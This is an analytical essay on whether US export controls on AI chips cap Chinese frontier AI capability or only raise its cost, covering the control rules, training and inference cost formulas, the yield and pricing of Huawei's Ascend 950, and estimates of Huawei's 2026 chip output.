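# Whether chip export controls limit frontier AI capability or only raise the cost of running it

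## What the controls restrict and the three effects to tell apart

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a licence, which the government often refuses, before sending China advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or the high-speed memory they depend on. WITA, a Washington trade association, dates the first set to 7 October 2022 in its guide *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, has revised them repeatedly since. Their official purpose is to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, including in defence and intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

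That purpose leaves open three possible effects. The rules might stop Chinese companies from training large models at all, limit how good the best Chinese model is at a given date, or only make each answer from a Chinese model more expensive to produce. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) complain that the US government has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

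### Chips, process nodes and memory

A chip is a piece of silicon, generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that GPUs suit AI because its core computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once. Engineers count this work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

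How fast a chip can be depends heavily on its process node, the generation of manufacturing that produced it. Nodes are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, so the chip does more arithmetic for the same silicon and power. The newest nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China, and CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* concludes that this should, in principle, rule out Chinese production at two and three nanometres. China can still make chips at older nodes. In September 2023 the Chinese electronics company Huawei announced a phone with a seven-nanometre processor from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026).

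Faster arithmetic doesn't help while a processor is waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips on top of one another, next to the processor, with a very wide connection between them. Memory has become a tighter constraint than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

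### The rules

Before 2022 the United States mostly went after named firms, Huawei above all. The October 2022 rule applied to the whole country and picked out chips by performance. The measure that BIS uses is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the 2 accounts for the two operations in each step. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. At 16 bits, a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second, a bit under a third of an H100's peak speed.

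As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it, the 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the data links on two of its chips, left the processors basically unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS closed that gap and also began to consider performance density (TPP divided by chip area), so that a small but advanced chip could no longer avoid the controls just by being small.

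The next rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* dates it to 2 December 2024. The rule covers HBM stacks on their own. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the processor's limits, so the rule mainly affects Chinese companies that want to buy memory for their own chips. The fullest account of the latest changes is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients.

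| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips above both the TPP and the data-link thresholds, and for advanced chipmaking tools; ends sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Del Sozzo and colleagues; Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density become the tests; ends sales of the A800 and H800 | Del Sozzo and colleagues; Congressional Research Service |
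| December 2024 | Country-wide control on HBM; more chipmaking tools; 140 more Chinese entities on the restricted list | CSIS; Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule": worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries, to close routes through third countries. BIS announces in May 2025 that it will not enforce the rule, and formally removes most of it in November 2026 | Congressional Research Service; Morrison Foerster |
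| April to August 2025 | BIS demands a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, then approves sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2025 | President Trump opens sales of the stronger H200; BIS formalises this on 13 January 2026, with case-by-case licences | Brookings; Tang and Tran |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China; in force from 19 November | Morrison Foerster |

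The US has both tightened and loosened the controls, and loosening them did not always lead to sales. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Because chips last for years, a Chinese company that legally bought H800s in the summer of 2023 could keep using them after the ban. A strong model released in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of that year's rules.

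### What the chips are for

A large language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each next token and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training then makes the model useful, and much of it now consists of running the model on problems, scoring its attempts and reinforcing the good ones. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The computation available for inference affects how many people can use a model and also the quality of its output, since some models give better answers when they use more computation on each one. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* cites OpenAI's o1, whose results improved when it ran longer on a problem.

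For a training run, one formula connects the chips to the calendar:

*T* = *F* / (*N* × *P* × *u* × *a*)

*T* is the time the run takes in seconds, *F* is the FLOP it needs, *N* is the number of chips, and *P* is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. The utilisation *u* is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, which is always well below one because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *a* is the share of the time that the cluster is running, and it is needed because something breaks almost every day in a system with tens of thousands of chips.

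The diffusion rule would have controlled the export of a closed American model's parameters if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each active parameter (each parameter the model uses for that token). A pre-training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is therefore enough to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. On 50,000 chips as fast as the H100, with 35% utilisation and a cluster that runs 90% of the time, the run would take about 73 days. With chips half as fast, it would take 147 days, or 73 days on 100,000 chips.

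Inference has a formula of its own, for the hardware cost of a token:

*c* = (*K* / *L* + *E*) / *Q*

*K* is the price of a chip together with its share of the server and network, *L* is its working life in hours, *E* is the cost of power for an hour, and *Q* is the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour. A company that rents chips pays a single price that covers everything in the top line plus the owner's margin. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour in late November 2026 for Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip by TPP in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. If the chip produces 2,000 tokens a second (an assumption; the real number varies enormously with the model), it produces 7.2 million an hour, at almost exactly $1 per million. A chip with the same hourly cost and half the output would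 produce them at $2 per million. The system has to read the active parameters from memory again for each new token, so *Q* often depends more on memory bandwidth than on peak arithmetic speed.

### Three effects

Training feasibility means whether a run of a given size can finish at all on the available chips. This is a low bar. In the example above, a developer with 5,000 chips instead of 50,000 would need about two years, which is possible in principle, though few developers would do it. A run is strictly infeasible only when something prevents it from finishing, such as a model too large for the cluster's memory or failures that occur faster than engineers can recover from them. So when a company reports that it trained a large model on restricted or domestically made chips, it has shown that a run of that size is feasible, but little else.

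The capability ceiling is the best model that a developer can build by a given date with the computing power it can get. Here the time is fixed, so the formula is solved for FLOP instead, *F* = *T* × *N* × *P* × *u* × *a*. In 100 days the developer with 50,000 chips can spend about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the one with 5,000 can spend a tenth of that. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP, so the ceiling can rise without more or better chips. The final training run also has to share the chips with experiments, post-training and paying customers.

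Per-token cost, the *c* in the inference formula, determines how cheaply a company can offer an existing model. A country could have a low capability ceiling and still have a low per-token cost.

The difference between a cost penalty and a quantity limit applies to all of these. A cost penalty is the extra money, power or engineering needed to do the same work on worse chips. In the training formula, *P* or *u* falls and the developer raises *N* to make up for it. Del Sozzo and colleagues provide a rough measure. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, for a time the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China, but only 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. A Chinese buyer could match one B300's peak with about two dozen H20s for around five times the price, before counting the additional power and networking. A rich company can pay that much more if it has to. The B300's advantage over the H200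 is smaller, at 3.54 times per chip and 2.57 times per dollar. These ratios compare peak arithmetic and leave out memory, so they overrate some chips and underrate others.

A developer cannot pay its way past a quantity limit, a cap on how many chips are available at any reasonable price. Under such a limit, *N* is fixed, and more money buys little except better engineering. The Business Times article has a current example. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter said it expects a year or more if it loses its access to computing power abroad. On that forecast, the next model would still be feasible but would come later, while American developers carried on, so Moonshot would have a lower capability ceiling at any given date.

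The same article shows how hard it can be to attribute a delay to chips. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed this partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule, in force for only a week, threatened to delay the launch further.

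### Who holds what

David Feith argues in a Hudson Institute piece that the controls limit frontier capability because they help keep Chinese chips falling further behind while frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, draws the policy conclusion that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

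Del Sozzo and colleagues come closest to the view that the controls only raise costs. They accept that the rules make computing power more expensive and harder to get in the short term, but see little evidence that the resulting gap will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had less computing power than its US competitors and still released a strong model far more cheaply. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that hardware controls are unlikely to slow how quickly rival states find better algorithms, though discovering a technique takes much less computing power than using it in a frontier model.

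A Brookings commentary argues that the controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency so much that Beijing would rather keep American chips out than depend on them. It also says that limits on computing power leave Chinese models months behind the American frontier. Brookings and Feith therefore largely agree about the present but differ over how long the shortage will last.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' case is also weakest on timing. Their main historical example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to stop the technology from spreading and which Britain dropped in the mid-nineteenth century. But a control that fails over decades can still work for five years, which is a long time in AI.

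Chinese analysts took a more divided view in November 2026, saying that the controls make frontier training harder but leave plenty of room for cheap deployment. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, who said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters cost so much. He added that China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, can already handle many inference tasks. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper with a strong incentive to promote domestic chips. It has much less incentive to report that the frontier gap may last, so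 that claim deserves more weight.

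## The cost of making an AI chip on an older process: Huawei's Ascend 950

The Ascend 950 is Huawei's most powerful AI chip, and SMIC makes its processors without EUV machines. Its cost is therefore a good test of how the controls on chipmaking tools affect the price of Chinese computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI hardware, gives the fullest account of the chip in its analysis of Huawei's plans to 2030.

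The 950 contains two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 400 mm² each. Together they perform 1 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of the H100 that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, or 2 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers.

Huawei pairs these dies with two kinds of memory. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has 144 GB with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. Generating the answer needs much more bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses a cheaper memory similar to LPDDR, and that Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Its evidence includes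 a purported photograph of the 950PR in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

### Density and extra exposures

SMIC makes the 950's dies on its N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with its N3P process. Nvidia is only now introducing Rubin, the generation that uses N3P, so the twofold gap does not yet apply to most Nvidia chips in use. TSMC makes Nvidia's B300 on a refined version of its 5-nanometre node. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* gives that node's density as 148 million, only 1.3 times SMIC's.

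Density therefore explains a small part of the B300's lead. The B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 6.75 times as many as the 950. It has roughly twice the silicon, because each of its two dies is close to the largest a lithography machine can print, about 850 mm². Combined with 1.3 times the density, that gives a factor of about 2.8. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from things like the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed and the power supply.

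SMIC reaches its density through multipatterning, which builds up a layer of the chip from several coarser patterns. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Without EUV, SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The tightest lines on N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, according to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026). Making them takes extra rounds of exposure, coating and etching, which must line up with one another to within a few nanometres.

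Multipatterning slows a factory because each extra round takes up machine time. If a layer needs three passes instead of one, the same machines finish a third as many wafers at that step. This is expensive because equipment makes up about 80% of the initial cost of a chip factory, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each round also adds a chance that a speck of dust or a misaligned pattern will ruin a circuit. Consistent with this, TSMC's 5-nanometre node, which replaced much of the multipatterning with single EUV exposures, had fewer defects than its 7-nanometre node at the same age.

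Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, finds that N+3's transistors also lack the speed and efficiency of those in modern nodes, though N+3 is as dense as TSMC's N6, a late 7-nanometre process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports the same weakness from a teardown of a phone processor.

### Yield

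A defect in the wrong place can ruin a die, and a bigger die is more likely to have one. If defects land at random, the yield (the share of dies that work) is

*Y* = e<sup>−*A* × *D*</sup>

*A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Each extra manufacturing step adds to *D*.

Epoch AI's example uses the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. Since −ln(0.70) is 0.357, *D* is 0.357 / 137, or about 0.0026 defects per mm². An 800 mm² die would then have 2.08 fatal defects on average, so only about 12% (e<sup>−2.08</sup>) of such dies would work. The table extends the example to Huawei's AI chips, using 70,700 mm² as the usable area of a standard 300 mm wafer, which ignores the waste around the edge.

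| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone) | 137 mm² | 70% | 361 | 361 |
| Ascend 950 (two dies) | 400 mm² | 35% | 62 | 31 |
| Ascend 910C (two dies) | 665 mm² | 18% | 19 | 9 |
| One large die | 800 mm² | 12% | 11 | 11 |

The 950 has 800 mm² of processor silicon, and splitting it into two 400 mm² dies nearly triples the number of working chips from each wafer. Each small die has a 35% chance of working, so the chance that two particular dies both work is 35% × 35%, or 12%, the same as for one large die. The gain comes entirely from testing the small dies before packaging, which lets the factory throw away the bad ones and pair up the good ones. A defect then wastes 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800 mm².

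This probably explains why Huawei shrank its dies. The 910C, its best chip of 2025, had two dies of about 665 mm², and TSMC reportedly made many of them. A mature factory can make dies that big economically, but SMIC mostly can't. With smaller dies, the 950 has less silicon than the 910C and so loses some arithmetic performance.

The 12% estimate depends heavily on the assumed 70% yield. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50% for SMIC at 7 nanometres, against 90% for TSMC, but doesn't give a die size. If the yield were 50% for a 665 mm² die, the formula would give 43% for an 800 mm² die and 66% for a 400 mm² one. Splitting the die would then produce 1.5 times as many chips instead of nearly three times. The formula also ignores that manufacturers can sell some faulty dies by switching off the defective core.

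Even under pessimistic assumptions, the older process adds little to the cost of one chip. A 7-nanometre wafer from TSMC cost about $9,300 in 2020, according to an estimate discussed below. At 31 chips per wafer, the processor silicon in a 950 would cost about $300. If SMIC charged three times as much, it would cost about $900, a small fraction of what an AI chip sells for.

Low yield matters more because it uses up wafers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran its factories at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. That figure covers all its factories, including those for much older chips, but it suggests SMIC has little spare capacity. A yield of 35% instead of 70% halves the number of working chips from a given set of machines, and export controls make it hard to add machines. Low yield therefore partly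 limits how many chips SMIC can make, as well as raising the cost of each one.

### What a buyer pays

Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT that analysts treat as authoritative. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, and every price comparison for the chip depends on that assumption. It uses roughly $40,000 for the B300. At these prices, the B300 provides 0.34 trillion 4-bit operations per second per dollar, about 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10. Both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar.

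The 950DT is a poor buy for pre-training and prefill, which depend mostly on arithmetic. For generating answers, it may offer about as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's chip. Nvidia probably does better in practice than these comparisons suggest, because its software is more mature and keeps its chips busier. Token output from real systems is therefore a better test than specifications. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system, which requires extra optical links and switches that the price of a single chip leaves out.

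The comparison was different in 2022. Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's Ascend 910B then matched the H100 on 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, with about a third of the speed at about a third of the price (about $16,000 against $44,000). The table compares the two generations on the assumption that the 950DT is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, which is the usual ratio.

| | Ascend 910B | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
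|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,000 | $44,000 | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 376 | 989 | about 500 | 2,500 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar (billion per second) | 22 | 22 | 25 | 63 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4 | 8 |
| Bandwidth per dollar (megabytes per second) | 100 | 75 | 200 | 200 |

At the assumed price, Huawei's 16-bit arithmetic per dollar has barely changed since 2022, while Nvidia's has almost tripled. The two companies were level in 2022, but Nvidia now offers about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar and 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, for which it has specially tuned its recent chips. Huawei has also lost its lead in bandwidth per dollar. The 2022 parity is not good evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability, because TSMC made more than 2 million dies for the 910B, ordered through shell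 companies, by an estimate that Blablová and Rahman report.

These are all prices, which can differ greatly from production costs. Nvidia's margin is high enough that its chips offer less performance per dollar than some of the chips Google designs for itself, according to Epoch AI's data on chip prices. That margin leaves room for weaker competitors. If Nvidia halved the price of the B300, it would offer almost seven times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and twice as much bandwidth per dollar, with no change in either company's technology.

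Huawei's price could also be below its costs. Blablová and Rahman argue that SMIC's low yields make its chips uneconomic without state support, and Beijing has spent heavily on SMIC. But SMIC as a whole is making money. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma 2026, *Global Times*) reports that its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123% higher than a year earlier. Because foreign chips are scarce, SMIC can pass some of its costs on to Chinese customers, who have few other suppliers. A buyer in Beijing may therefore pay more or less than the chip costs to make, and we can't tell which from the assumed $20,000.

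### The 2020 argument about old nodes

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann first argued that old nodes are uneconomic for AI in *AI Chips*, written in 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that using older AI chips raises total costs at least tenfold, mainly through electricity, because bigger transistors use more energy for each operation. A companion CSET brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, gives the same factor of ten over a chip's typical three-year life.

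Khan and Mann also estimated what TSMC would charge to make a chip. They started with a hypothetical 5-nanometre chip with 90.7 billion transistors on 610 mm² and priced an equivalent one at older nodes, where it would be larger. The article *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces their results, and dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the implied number of chips per wafer.

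| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Implied chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

Wafers made on newer processes cost far more but carry more chips, so the price per chip fell as processes shrank to 7 nanometres, then stopped falling. According to Khan and Mann's figures, a company limited to 7 nanometres in 2020 paid no more for its silicon than one using 5 nanometres.

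In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020), Scotten Jones, who sells commercial models of chip costs, found errors in these numbers. He objects that Khan and Mann write off about 25% of the remaining value of TSMC's equipment each year, while TSMC writes off equal amounts over five years. They also assume the same profit margin at every node. As a result, their price is too low for the old 90-nanometre node and too high for 5 nanometres. Jones says the figures aren't off by an order of magnitude. Correcting them would make the newest nodes look cheaper and the oldest more expensive, which would strengthen the general argument.

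The factor of ten is harder to apply to Huawei because the companion brief counted any node of 16 nanometres or smaller as state-of-the-art, which would have included SMIC's N+3. Its comparison was with chips from nodes a decade or more old. The report with Khan and Mann's prices gives a much smaller penalty for a one-generation gap, where a 5-nanometre chip uses 30% less power than a 7-nanometre one at the same speed.

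In a more recent comparison, Huawei's 910B wastes energy relative to Nvidia's H100, but AI chips have become so expensive that the waste adds little to the total cost. Matching one H100's peak 16-bit performance takes 2.63 of the 910Bs, which together draw about 1,050 watts against the H100's 700. Over three years of continuous use, at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 910Bs would use about $2,770 of electricity and the H100 about $1,840. The difference of roughly $900 is 2% of what either buyer spent on hardware and power together, not counting the extra cooling and space.

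*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, goes further and argues that newer nodes do little for AI in the first place. It divides a program's running time into three shares, for operations that depend on memory bandwidth (*r*<sub>b</sub>), on arithmetic (*r*<sub>c</sub>) and on delays within the chip (*r*<sub>l</sub>). If a new node speeds these up by factors of *s*<sub>b</sub>, *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>l</sub>, the whole program speeds up by

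*S* = 1 / (*r*<sub>b</sub>/*s*<sub>b</sub> + *r*<sub>c</sub>/*s*<sub>c</sub> + *r*<sub>l</sub>/*s*<sub>l</sub>)

For language models the article sets the shares at 26%, 64% and 10%. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster, but *s*<sub>b</sub> stays at 1 because a chip on an old node can use the same external memory, so the whole program runs only 2.9 times faster. Going from 7 to 3 nanometres makes the program 1.45 times faster. Cost is not much of a reason to switch either, since the article estimates that a transistor costs 19% less at 3 nanometres than at 7, and only 4% less than at 5.

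Energy follows a similar pattern. *Exstill* (2026) compares the 45-nanometre node with a much newer one and finds that arithmetic took 2.1 to 4.3 times less energy on the newer node, while reading conventional external memory took the same amount on both.

The article promotes its own 12-nanometre chip design, and it takes its shares from BERT, a much older language model. These shares vary a lot between workloads, and pre-training a large model should gain more from a new node than generating answers does. The article also assumes that a designer on an old node can get the best memory, which Huawei can't because of the separate controls on HBM. Still, the 1.45-times gain is far below the B300's 6.75-times lead over the 950, which fits the earlier finding that density explains only part of that lead.

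Khan and Mann's work is therefore a sound argument against using very old chips, but not a reliable estimate of what Huawei loses by using an older process. In a companion brief, they also suggested that a concerted effort could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. By the brief's fixed threshold of 16 nanometres, China was producing such chips well before 2030. But the brief also describes state-of-the-art chips as using technology up to five years old. By that moving standard the forecast still looks good, since TSMC started mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018.

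### Rubin and stacked dies

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to Rubin and a larger version, Rubin Ultra. For 2028 it estimates a lead of 9 to 18 times. The range is wide partly because Nvidia may still change Rubin Ultra's design.

The effect on cost depends on what Nvidia charges for Rubin. Epoch AI's ratios imply that a Rubin GPU does about 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and its memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second. Rubin would have to cost about $104,000 for the 950DT to remain only 3.4 times worse on arithmetic per dollar, and $110,000 for the two to stay level on bandwidth per dollar. At $60,000, which is 1.5 times the price of a B300, the 950DT would be 5.8 times worse on arithmetic per dollar and 1.8 times worse on bandwidth per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that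 Nvidia's release prices double only about every five years, while 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years. Together, these trends double arithmetic per dollar every two years, so a price above $100,000 would be a sharp break from the past.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. But the 960 stays on N+3, and the 970 will probably move to a node with only about 20% more density. To make the 970 four times as fast as the 950, Huawei would need roughly 3.3 times as much silicon in each package, unless better design reduces that amount. More silicon means more wafers, more memory and more expensive packaging failures, so each chip will cost more as it gets faster. Huawei's chips would get closer to Nvidia's in speed, but their cost per operation wouldn't fall much.

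Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack one logic die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei has started with phones. Its Mate XT 2, launched in September 2026, has the first high-performance processor made this way, the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to People's Daily's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Huawei reports that its folded 2026 phone chip has 54% more transistors per area, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed.

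AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and the heat has to escape through the stack. Yield is also worse. If a factory bonds two dies without testing them first, the stack works only if both dies do. With Epoch AI's assumed defect rate, about half of the stacks of two phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% of the stacks of two 800 mm² dies. The 950 benefits from testing dies before pairing them, but LogicFolding mostly depends on bonding whole wafers together, which gives up that benefit.

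Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030. By then Nvidia should have been selling its own stacked design, Feynman, for about two years, reportedly with dies made on a 1.6-nanometre process. US export controls still leave Huawei room to stack two layers, because they exclude most of the tools for bonding them. But they do cover the equipment that fills the vertical connections through the silicon, which Huawei would need for three or more layers.

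## How many chips China can make: Huawei's 2026 output and its Horinger data centre

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's B300 could buy seven Ascend 950s instead, at about three and a half times the price for the same computing power. Export controls only raise costs in this way as long as Huawei has enough chips to sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 it made in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips. With its current mix of chips, Huawei would have to make about 39 million to match Nvidia's total computing power. It can't get enough memory to make anywhere near that many, so the controls also limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy.

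### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory supplies because it thinks Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of processors. It works out how much of each kind of memory Huawei can get and which Ascend chip can use it. The last column of the table gives each group in H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 950 counted as 0.51 H100e and a 910C as 0.76.

| Source of the memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100e |
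|---|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's 2026 chips add up to about 870,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million H100e. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extreme of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches 6%.

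Some of these rows are much less certain than others. The 750,000 figure is a production plan that the press attributed to Huawei. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled memory from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The total is better supported, since the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also estimated 4% of Nvidia's computing power for 2026, using assumptions it considered generous to Huawei.

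Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese companies produce, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100e. That is still under 5% of Nvidia's output, and the comparison leaves out the chips that Google and other American companies design for themselves.

China has more computing power than its own production suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States. That gap of about seven to one is much smaller than the 25-to-one gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's, partly because Chinese companies have bought so many foreign chips.

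### Memory

In the last months of 2024, before the US control on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them went to Huawei, or about 166 million GB. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used roughly 122 million GB on 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (128 GB each), assuming a fifth of the packages failed during assembly. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because smuggled memory used in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for that many more chips, which brings the total to the 430,000 in the table.

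Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. The 910C, which uses that memory, provides more than a third of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 output, and Huawei can't repeat that production in 2027 without new foreign memory. It couldn't have saved the stockpile for its newer 950DT chip, which needs faster HBM.

The main replacement is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker. XMC makes perhaps a tenth as much HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that it will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. So a wafer counts towards 2026 only if CXMT started it by about July, when the rate was still well below 30,000. Without these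 two timing assumptions, the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM would be four times as high. Under the same assumptions, this output should grow a lot in 2027 even if CXMT stops expanding.

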